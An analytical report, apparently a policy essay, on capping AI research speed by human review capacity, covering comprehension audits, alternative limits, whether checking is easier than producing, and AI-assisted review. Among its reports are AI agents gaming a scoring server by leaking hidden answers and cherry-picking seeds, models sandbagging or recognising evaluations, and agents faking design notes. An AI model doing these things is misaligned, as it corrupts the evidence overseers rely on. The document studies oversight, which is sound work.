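| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team made its decisions | Thorough answers to any question |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results | Good knowledge and signs of proper care |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

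At least one member of the team must be able to answer on each important point, but no one has to know everything. The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less critical area and a deadline for closing it. A contribution fails if the team has even one critical gap or repeatedly gives weak answers about an important part of the work.

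After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including releases for internal testing. The pause ends when the auditors confirm the team understands the work. If a team cannot meet the auditors in time, the same restrictions apply until the meeting takes place. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

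Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which they drafted with an AI model. In one, a team has built a tool that runs many training experiments, ranks the resulting models by a combined score and passes the best one to other teams. Every change has gone through review and the automated tests pass. The team leader explains the design well and says the tool leaves out any run that stops early. But the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

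In the other case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. Under questioning, he admits that he can't justify leaving out the first. The team passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what he did and what was wrong with it. Comprehension audits are meant to detect lost understanding, so a team can pass one with a bad result. The company still needs other people to check whether the results are right.

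### How many audits are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of all contributions would fail an audit. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, *n* audits all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a failure rate of 25% (*p* = 0.25), the chance of finding at least one failure is just under 99% with 16 audits and slightly more than 99% with 17. Bodkin and colleagues calculated the figures for failure rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, and the 1% row uses the same formula.

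| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a small number, but it would reliably reveal that a company had lost control of 25% of its work. It would probably miss a problem that affected one contribution in a hundred. Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to rely on warning signs to find rarer failures, but the formula applies only when auditors choose contributions at random.

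The independence assumption could easily fail. Auditors need time to learn each part of a company, so they would naturally do several audits in each team they get to know. Suppose they do 17 audits in only four teams, and each team understands either all of its work or none of it. If a quarter of teams understand none of theirs, the chance of finding a failure is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The calculation also assumes that an audit always exposes a team that does not understand its work. If it does so only half the time, 17 independent audits give a 90% chance instead of 99%, and reaching 99% would take 35.

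Finding a failure also does not by itself stop the other bad work. The company in the example accepts 10,400 contributions a quarter. If 25% of them would fail an audit, the 17 audits would expose about four of those 2,600. The other 2,596 or so would go ahead unless the company slowed all its teams in response. The demand that repeated failures lead to suspension affects the pace of research more than the number of audits does.

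Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, with two full-time auditors. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours from the company's staff. At that rate, the 200 weekly reviewer hours in the example would cover about four audits a week. Over a quarter, that is enough to detect a 10% failure rate with near certainty, but not a 5% rate. The 800 small contributions might also group into far fewer large ones under the auditors' definition, so each audit would cover more of the work. The pilot would carry no penalties. If it found no gaps, that could mean that the staff understand their work or that the audits don't detect much, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot could not distinguish between these explanations.

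### Other things a limit could count

A rule based on hours of review would be awkward for outsiders to enforce. Other proposals would tie the pace of AI research to computing power, the age or ability of the models doing the research, or how well a model predicts text.

| Quantity | How easy to measure | Easiest way round the limit | What an outside checker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Hours are easy to count, attention is not | Approve work without reading it | Long-term access to staff, code and logs |
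| Computing power | Easy, since chips and electricity are physical | Relabel the research, or get more from each chip | Records of chips and of what ran on them |
| Lag before a model may do AI research | Easy, if everyone agrees when training ended | Keep improving an old model | Logs of which models staff use, and for what |
| Capability checkpoint | Fairly easy, until models outgrow the tests | Make the model look weaker than it is | Access to unreleased models, and private tests |
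| Pretraining loss | One number, but hard to compare between companies | Improve the model after pretraining | The model and a shared test text |

Limits on computing are the oldest of these ideas. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would have held the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%, but deliberately left open how to measure that growth. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes rules for how companies divide up their computing. A government would adjust these rules as models became more capable.

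A limit on computing power has the big advantage that inspectors can count chips, but computing power is becoming a worse guide to progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing more efficiently. METR's study of Anthropic supports this view. *KI macht sich selber besser* (stol.it) quotes METR as saying that faster growth in training compute does not explain the higher pace. A fixed cap would still slow research, but companies could get more out of the same chips every month, perhaps with help from agents whose work nobody has read.

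AI Futures Project also suggests that companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days. A lag requires no judgement about what a model can do, and it gives people time to study the model before it starts changing its successors. Its weak point is defining when training has finished, because companies often keep training a model after they first use it. A company could add new training to a nine-month-old model and claim it was still the old one. A lag also doesn't limit output, so 30,000 agents running on a nine-month-old model may still produce more than anyone can read.

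Capability checkpoints, which tie a pause or new safeguards to a model's test scores, would give companies a reason to cheat by making a model score just below the threshold, whereas they normally want high scores. AI Futures Project would use private tests that companies can't prepare for, and let outside evaluators examine internal models. A model might still behave differently if it recognised the test, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* expects models to become better at recognising evaluations.

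METR, an outside organization, has already tried something similar, spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research and unreleased models. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence meets a threshold worded like this, and a company will be reluctant to decide against itself.

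OpenAI's pretraining measure avoids that problem by using a number, the model's log-perplexity. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and average −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. OpenAI uses a sample of its own code, on which GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. It reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and expects more surprising abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

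*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. A limit of 0.70 would therefore affect companies soon, if other companies' scores were comparable.

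Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other labs' figures are not available and that labs split text into tokens in different ways. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test without its private code. A company close to the limit could also choose a test text that its model predicts badly. OpenAI admits that nobody knows how low the score can go, and that near the bottom small improvements will mean larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals on the score would then allow bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

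None of these other quantities measures whether anyone understands the work. A government enforcing a limit on a reluctant company would do best to limit computing power, because it could check the company's chips without the company's cooperation. Review is a better basis for a rule that a company applies to itself or that auditors enforce from inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

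### How people might get round an audit

An audit is of little use if the auditors are easy to satisfy. They may be lenient because they lack expertise, or because they depend on the company for money or continued access. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an auditing firm that offends one of them could lose much of its business. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer that the law require audits, that companies not choose their own auditors, and that a separate board supervise the auditors. In the pilot, they would also have two auditors grade each audit separately, and aim for 90% agreement. But two auditors can agree and both be too lenient. A better test might be to ask a few teams to submit some work they had deliberately not read, and see whether the auditors noticed.

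Teams might also cram once they know which contributions the auditors chose. To limit this, auditors prepare in secret, give short notice, and look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, such as design notes from the time. They also ask follow-up questions, which is how the hypothetical team with the ranking tool failed. Cramming will become easier as AI systems get better at explaining code, and an agent could write convincing design notes for work that nobody read. Someone who crams ends up understanding that contribution, but the sample becomes misleading, because the auditors would take it as evidence that the company understands the thousands of contributions they didn't choose.

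An audit could also make engineers scapegoats for systems they had no real chance to understand. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid companies to punish people for a failed audit and would make an executive responsible for correcting the failure. This would protect individuals in principle, but it wouldn't give them more time to review. If the 20 reviewers in the example had to answer for all 800 contributions, each would have 40 a week, with 15 minutes for each, and would fail their audits however conscientious they were. The rule is fair to them only if a failed audit leads the company to give them less to review.

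Finally, a team might split a large change into pieces that each look harmless. The definition of a contribution is meant to prevent this by counting a hundred small changes with one purpose as a single contribution. A team also gains little from splitting under a cap on reviewer hours, because the pieces together take at least as long to read as the whole.

This works as long as someone can say whose purpose the work served. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who described a stage of AI adoption in which Claude starts most of the agents and people step in only when something looks wrong. Cherny wrote in July that Anthropic was moving towards this stage. There may then be no engineer who directed the work, so the company would have to assign each stream of work to a person before the auditors had anyone to question.

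## The case that checking is easier than producing

If a person can judge a month's work in an hour, waiting for that judgement delays research very little. A company whose work was mostly this easy to check could adopt a review limit with almost no downside, and agents would have to become enormously productive before the limit slowed its research. The best-known argument that research is easier to check than to produce comes from Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which Leike published while working on alignment at OpenAI.

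Leike claims that evaluating work is easier than generating it in many fields, and probably in alignment research too. He therefore wants AI systems to generate most alignment research while people spend their time evaluating it. He would discard any AI-produced research that people cannot rigorously evaluate, which is close to what supporters of a review limit want. But he expects evaluation to take so little effort that research would still speed up substantially.

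Some of his examples come from everyday life. Football fans can see who is winning although few could play in the match, and buyers compare smartphones that they could never build. His best example for research is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, with four reviewers spending about three hours each. When the conference gave the same papers to two separate committees, the committees still agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

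On those figures, a researcher who only reviewed papers could get through more than 80 in the time it takes to write one. But Leike is comparing reviewers with human authors, and agents don't need 1,000 hours to write a paper. Review becomes the bottleneck once agents produce more than about 80 times as many papers as the reviewers would have written themselves.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the NeurIPS experiments much less favourably, reporting that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two descriptions are compatible. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they share half of their choices, each accepts 12.5% of papers that the other rejects, so they agree on the remaining 75%. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5%. The 12 hours therefore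 give a real but fairly weak signal, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to examine the core arguments and not to verify every line, so a bug in the code could easily go unnoticed.

### Solutions that are easy to recognise

Leike also appeals to computer science. Solving a hard Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed grid takes a minute, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If so, checking a solution to those problems is easier than producing one.

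The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The analogy therefore shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually finishes, such as one that prints "hello". But no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

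Defenders of the argument reply that a reviewer only has to judge the program in front of her, not every possible program, and can send it back if she isn't sure. Suppose she asks for a program that halts, and an agent submits one that tests the even numbers above 2 in turn until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether that program halts, because nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture. The reviewer can reject it without knowing and ask for one that obviously halts.

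This answers the halting example well, but it requires reviewers to reject work that is hard to check, even when it may be right. That matters little for ordinary code, which can usually be written more plainly, but a surprising result about how models learn may have no plainer version.

Wentworth also argues that verification gets much harder when the producer may be trying to fool the verifier, because the reviewer has to consider every input, while the producer needs only one that the reviewer forgot. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if a missed error carried the death penalty. His opponents answer that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegation, like the policing of fraud, needs only a reasonable chance of catching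 a fault. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. A reasonable chance is enough for a script that draws charts, but it is a poor safeguard for a data filter that shapes every later model.

The defenders have a better reply when the reviewer has help. She may fail to find a security hole in a program, but if someone else finds one and shows her how to exploit it, she can run the attack and see whether it works. This reply requires someone who reliably finds the holes, so it is an argument for AI-assisted review.

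Leike concedes that checking is sometimes harder than producing. He notes that it is easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also describes a way to plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, which a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss. A reviewer who suspects that code is malicious can't safely run it to test it, and Leike thinks it might then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw.

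### When good candidates are rare

A quick check can be accurate and still pass mostly bad work. Suppose agents produce 100 candidate improvements to a training recipe, of which 2 help. The check passes both good ones and 5% of the 98 bad ones, which is about 5. About 7 candidates pass, and only 2 of those, or 29%, are good.

In general, if a share *p* of the candidates is good, and the check passes a share *s* of the good ones and *f* of the bad ones, then the good share of what passes is

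*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table assumes that the check passes every good candidate (*s* = 1).

| Share of candidates that are good | Check passes 5% of bad ones | Check passes 1% of bad ones | Check passes 0.1% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A careful human researcher rarely submits an idea she doesn't believe in, so perhaps half of what she submits is good, and a check that wrongly passes 5% of bad work is adequate. Agents can try nearly everything, including ideas that are unlikely to work, so a company that replaces her with agents and keeps the same check could move from the bottom row of the table to the top.

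The check is still useful because it cuts 100 candidates to 7, which a person can read properly. At that rate, the company whose agents delivered 800 contributions a week to reviewers with time for 100 would have about 55 left to read. But the bad candidates among them have all passed the check, so the reviewer has to look for problems it doesn't measure.

The 5% chance that a bad idea passes may also rise if an agent can resubmit it. If the agent submits the same bad idea 20 times with different random seeds, and the attempts are independent, the idea has a 64% chance of passing at least once. About 63 of the 98 bad candidates would then pass, and only 3% of the candidates that pass would be good.

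Training an agent to pass the check can have a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever the agent did to pass, whether that was good work or a trick. If training raises the share of good candidates from 2% to 20%, but also teaches the agent to get half of its bad candidates through, then 20 good and 40 bad candidates pass out of every 100. The agent produces good candidates ten times as often, but its approved work is only slightly more reliable than before, at 33%.

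The usual defence is to test on held-out data, which the agents don't tune against. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, improve a program that processes Quran recitation data. Codex scored 6 to 10 times better than Claude on the tuning data, but this advantage vanished on the held-out data. The evidence is thin, with only three runs per agent. Codex still did better on the held-out data when a rare and erratic kind of error was excluded, so its extra tuning achieved something, although much less than the original scores suggested.

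### Research with a clear score

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has tuned models by hand for more than a decade, described letting an agent do the tuning. According to Fortune (2026), the agent spent two days tuning the training of a small language model, ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training time. Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* instead describes one overnight run, in which the agent found adjustments that Karpathy had missed in months of work, including some that interact with each other.

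Fewer than 3% of the 700 experiments produced an improvement, which is close to the rate in the top row of the table. The low rate didn't matter much, because a computer can measure training time precisely and the larger model provided a second, independent test.

Karpathy concluded that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck," but he limited this to work with an objective measure and expects much less from agents on anything "softer." He objected to researchers having to be present to prompt the next experiment, so a company could follow his advice and still have someone read the 20 successful changes before merging them. That would take perhaps an afternoon, and nobody would have to read the other 680 experiments.

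Agents have made similar gains in machine learning for the sciences. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four agents on 20 benchmarks with strong published results, and all four beat those results on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average gain, 10.4%, though much of it came from a few very large gains, including one of 64%.

Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial is the most detailed test of how far such scores can be trusted. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues, reports that agents closed 97% of the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one, while two people closed 23%. Both models were small and open, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The strong model had to learn from the weak one's answers to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model, trained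 on correct answers, is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the strong model to 70% closes half the gap.

The human baseline came from tuning four methods from earlier work. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days in isolated workspaces, sharing findings on a forum and sending predictions to a server that returned only the score. The researchers say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent proposing them. This is about the most direct evidence there is for Leike's claim, although it is their impression and nobody timed the work.

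The score measured something narrower than what the researchers cared about. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems but only 47% on coding, which was still twice the human figure. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the result was due to their own simple way of extracting the model's preferences, and they tried only one idea. But they also say that the agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and data they are given. Researchers may therefore still need to run an expensive check after a low-cost one on a small model.

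The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the weak model altogether. On coding, where they had to judge whether programs were right, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. Agents also tried many random seeds, kept the best and built on it. In the cleverest trick, an agent got hidden answers out of the scoring server by changing one prediction and resubmitting everything, since a higher score meant the new answer was right.

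None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. A limit on submissions helped only when it was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. People detected and disqualified the cheating entries. The researchers had chosen the problem because it had a score, but reading the score alone would not have been enough to catch the cheating. Anthropic concludes that automated researchers need evaluations they can't tamper with and human inspection of their methods as well as their results.

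Results transferred better in a later Anthropic study, in which Claude found fixes for all 10 alignment failures it was given. The fixes improved the target benchmarks without making the model less capable, and the best also worked on benchmarks that the researchers had withheld and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while human researchers closed 20%. Some of the human researchers had at most eight hours, which is little time to learn a problem. Still, the study is good evidence that agents can find fixes that work on tests they have not seen.

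Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. Human reviewers could then cover far more work, because one well-designed test can screen thousands of experiments. But designing the test is itself research that people have to get right, and in this trial they needed several attempts.

### Research without a score

Much research starts with a question and no agreed measure of success. To test agents on this kind of work, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. Those researchers set the questions without hinting at an approach, and later graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

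One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for Claude Opus 4.8, additional GPU credit, their own computer and access to the open internet. They could launch helper agents and get feedback from several AI reviewers. They did all the engineering without help. They also read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven people Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed on this point expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

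The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1. In the personality paper, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and verbose, trained the model on text typical of each trait, and measured success by counting words typical of that trait. David Africa, one of the reviewers, called this measure weak and potentially circular. A higher count would not necessarily show much about personality.

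The agent working on the detector tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none beat existing methods, and concluded that such signals could not work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, compared this to a proof by example. He also found that the alternative the agent recommended largely repeated published work.

Both agents began with ideas that the authors thought reasonable and similar to what they had first tried themselves. The agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, quickly gave up on them and never started again. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent left more than half of its Claude budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.

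Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, unlike the weak-to-strong agents, which were trying to raise a score. The main problem was poor judgement about what to test and what would count as an answer. However, the sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the questions in their own way and were co-authors of the study. Some members of the team were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. A second run of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool, failed in much the same way. The results describe models from the middle of 2026, and the team planned to repeat the test with newer ones.

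The study supports Leike in one respect. The reviewers easily recognised that the papers were bad, and the agents' own AI reviewer, using a NeurIPS review form, never recommended acceptance. But the sample contained no good papers, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper.

The human check also depended on more than the days the experts spent on it. They had already spent months on the same question, which is a large part of why they could see what was wrong. The agents had produced each paper in six days. Research that agents start on their own will often have no human author who knows the question that well, so a reviewer would have to learn the subject first. That can take longer than the agents took to write the paper.

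### Machine-checked proofs

Leike's argument works best for formal proofs that a program such as Lean can check. If the checking program is sound, effectively no bad proofs pass, regardless of how long they are or whether the agent was trying to deceive anyone. This holds even if only one attempt in a million succeeds or the agent was trained against the check.

A person must still confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company wants proof that a sorting program works, and an agent proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that theorem, which should also have required the output to contain exactly the items that went in. An agent might also prove a theorem that is true only because its assumptions contradict each other and so can never all hold, or slip in an extra axiom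 that assumes the hard part of the proof. The reviewer can get a list of the axioms automatically, but she has to read the definitions herself.

When software checks a formal proof, a reviewer needs to read only the theorem and its definitions. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so one person could accept a great deal of formal work in a day. This saves less time if the agents also write the definitions, since a short theorem can rest on hundreds of lines of them.

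For AI research, the larger difficulty is still that few important claims take this form. An agent could prove that no conversation labelled deceptive by the English-only filter's classifier ever reaches the training set. The proof would be valid, but deceptive French conversations would still get through because the classifier never labelled them. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a classifier recognises deception or whether a new training recipe improves a model.

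### How much research has a check people can trust

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a single number. Much of the rest is what he calls normal science, which people evaluate with experiments and sometimes with formal methods such as mathematical proof. The remainder is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. His examples include philosophy, forecasts and, within alignment, threat models, overall strategies and arguments that a system is safe.

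Karpathy's and Anthropic's agents worked on problems with a numerical score to improve. The case for easy checking is strong for such problems, as long as somebody watches for cheating and tests the result elsewhere. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science because scientists have a good record of eventually agreeing on which results hold up. But the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues set also fall under normal science, and experts still took days to judge the answers, so a good record over decades does not mean that each check is quick.

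Conceptual research has a much worse record of settling disputes, since philosophers and political thinkers disagree for centuries. The concern about fuzzy tasks in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is about this kind of research, and it is one reason to expect people to check alignment work more slowly than capabilities work. Carlsmith adds that a reviewer can usually assume a colleague is trying to do good research. She may not be able to assume this of an AI system, so she has to find more of the evidence in the work itself.

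He is cautiously optimistic that experiments can take people most of the way to AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, and that those systems could then help with the conceptual part. He does not claim to know this will be enough.

The main disagreement is therefore over how much of the AI research that matters can be checked reliably. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the NeurIPS test, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that agents will bring quick progress where success is easy to verify, as it is for efficiency, but that this will not lead to broad recursive self-improvement. Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for poor judgement by running a huge number of cheap experiments. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended work.

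Under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends heavily on how much of research is checkable. If agents do the checkable part 100 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up about 2 times when half of it is checkable, 9 times when 90% is, and 50 times when 99% is.

People can also disagree about the share because they want the check to cover different things. Karpathy's 20 changes had an excellent check for training speed, but a timer would not show whether a similar change also affected how a model treats its users. An engineer who cares about speed could call such a change verified, while a supporter of a review limit could say that nobody had checked it.

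## The case that AI reviewers will keep up

AI agents can attempt the work of review, such as reading code, rerunning an analysis and judging whether a result holds. A company that runs more agents to produce research can also run more agents to review it. If those agents review well, review capacity grows along with output and no longer depends on how many qualified people the company can hire.

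If a company assigns one agent in five to review and then doubles its computing power, it gets twice as many authors and twice as many reviewers, so each reviewer has as much to read as before. If the reviewers were a fixed number of people, each would have twice as much to read. Lermen's 10,000-fold gap between what agents write and what people can read doesn't arise with AI reviewers, because a model reads text faster than it writes it.

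AI reviewers could make projects much faster. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, agents made production 10 times faster but review still took 20 days, so the project took 28 days. If AI reviewers also cut the review to 2 days, the project would take 10 days. Nothing is lost if the 2-day review catches as many faults as the 20-day review did.

Anthropic already works partly this way. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announces a customer version of the company's own automated reviewer, a team of agents that checks nearly every pull request. It cites a 200% rise in code output per engineer over a year and customers' reports of skimming many pull requests. The page is an advertisement, so it is better evidence that companies are struggling to keep up with review than that the product helps.

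### How AI systems can share the reviewing

An AI reviewer searches the work for faults and reports them with evidence. A person then only has to judge the report, which is often much quicker than searching. For example, if a filter removes deceptive conversations only in English, an AI reviewer might test it in ten languages and attach three deceptive French conversations that got through. A human reviewer who would have needed an hour to find the problem could confirm it in a minute. But when the AI reports nothing, she learns little, because she can't tell whether the filter works or the AI never tried French.

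Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which supports this use. But Anthropic published no count of false alarms with the estimate, and a tool that flagged every change would have caught all of the bugs. A test on past changes also doesn't measure whether engineers would believe the warnings and act on them.

AI can also summarise a large body of work so that a person knows where to look. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built a tool that does this for the output of FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 research papers in about 417 hours without human help. They took the first 103 papers, each of which already had a review and a score from an AI reviewer. A language model extracted the weaknesses from the reviews, and people checked and sorted them. Papers with low scores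 were more likely to have weak baselines, missing related work or too little statistical testing. A researcher can use the tool's charts to see which faults recur and which papers deserve a proper reading.

The summary can be no better than the reviews it is based on. About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the score is little help in choosing among them. Pal and Mueller say their tool does not check scientific claims, and that automated reviewers may reproduce errors like those in the papers.

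In triage, a cheap AI reviewer reads everything and passes the doubtful cases to a more expensive reviewer or a person. In the earlier example, the company's agents deliver 800 contributions a week, 40 of which (5%) contain a serious fault, and its people can review 100. If the AI reviewer flags 80% of the faulty contributions and 9% of the sound ones, it passes on 32 faulty and about 68 sound contributions, or about 100 in total, which people can review.

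If people still catch only half of the faults in what they read, they find 16 of the 32 that the AI reviewer flagged. The 16 they miss and the 8 that were never flagged get through, which makes 24, compared with 37 or 38 when people check a random sample. If the AI reviewer also explains what it suspects, and people therefore confirm nine-tenths of the faults it flags, only about 11 get through. Eight of those were never flagged, so no person will see them.

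Triage is sensitive to false alarms. If the reviewer flagged 20% of the sound work, people would receive 184 contributions and the backlog would return. Triage also gives only a one-off gain. In this example it lets people oversee eight times as much work, but if output doubles every year, that gain will be used up in three years. After that, the company must hire more people or let the AI reviewers settle more of the doubtful cases. The process can keep up with output indefinitely only if people decide a smaller and smaller share of the cases.

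Debate is designed for work that a person couldn't judge alone, even with plenty of time. One AI system defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person judges. Suppose the claim that a filter removes all deceptive conversations rests on 1,000 steps, grouped into ten parts. The attacker picks the weakest part it can find, the defender divides that part into ten, and the attacker picks again. After three rounds, the judge has to judge only one step, perhaps the assumption that the filter's classifier recognises deception in French, which she can test directly.

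This depends on the attacker finding the real weakness. If the two debaters are copies of the same model, both may fail to think of French, and the judge will hear a competent debate about a different issue.

### Trials of AI-assisted review

The largest controlled comparison comes from social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest had ChatGPT do the work with minimal human oversight. Each team tried to reproduce published results from leading journals, looked for coding errors, and proposed further robustness checks.

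| Type of team | Results reproduced | Major coding errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | Most |
| AI-assisted | 91% | Fewer than human-only teams |
| AI-led | 37% | Fewest |

If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 34 teams, and the gap between 94% and 91% is about one team. The difference in major errors matters more for review. In the working-paper version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), the AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than the AI-led teams, but significantly fewer than the human-only teams. Perhaps the assisted teams relied on ChatGPT to find errors they would otherwise have looked for themselves, or spent their time directing it.

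The trial used an old version of ChatGPT, since the working paper dates from January 2025. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI can do, and AI can now do much more. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and code behind 54 papers and had them reproduce 221 results. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, got 93.4% of the results right, and every result right for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1% of the results right, and every result right for 35.8% of the papers.

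These figures aren't directly comparable with the 37%. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same when people ran the code three times, whereas the teams in the earlier study worked with whatever the journals had published. The agents also had to reproduce numbers, not find mistakes in the code that produced them, and a reproduced number can still be wrong.

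The ten impossible tasks lacked some of the data or code, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when given only the code and data. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude (19 correct answers in 30 attempts) and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the problem is relevant to companies, where an AI reviewer usually sees the author's claims along with the code. Hiding the claims until the reviewer has its own result would be a simple precaution.

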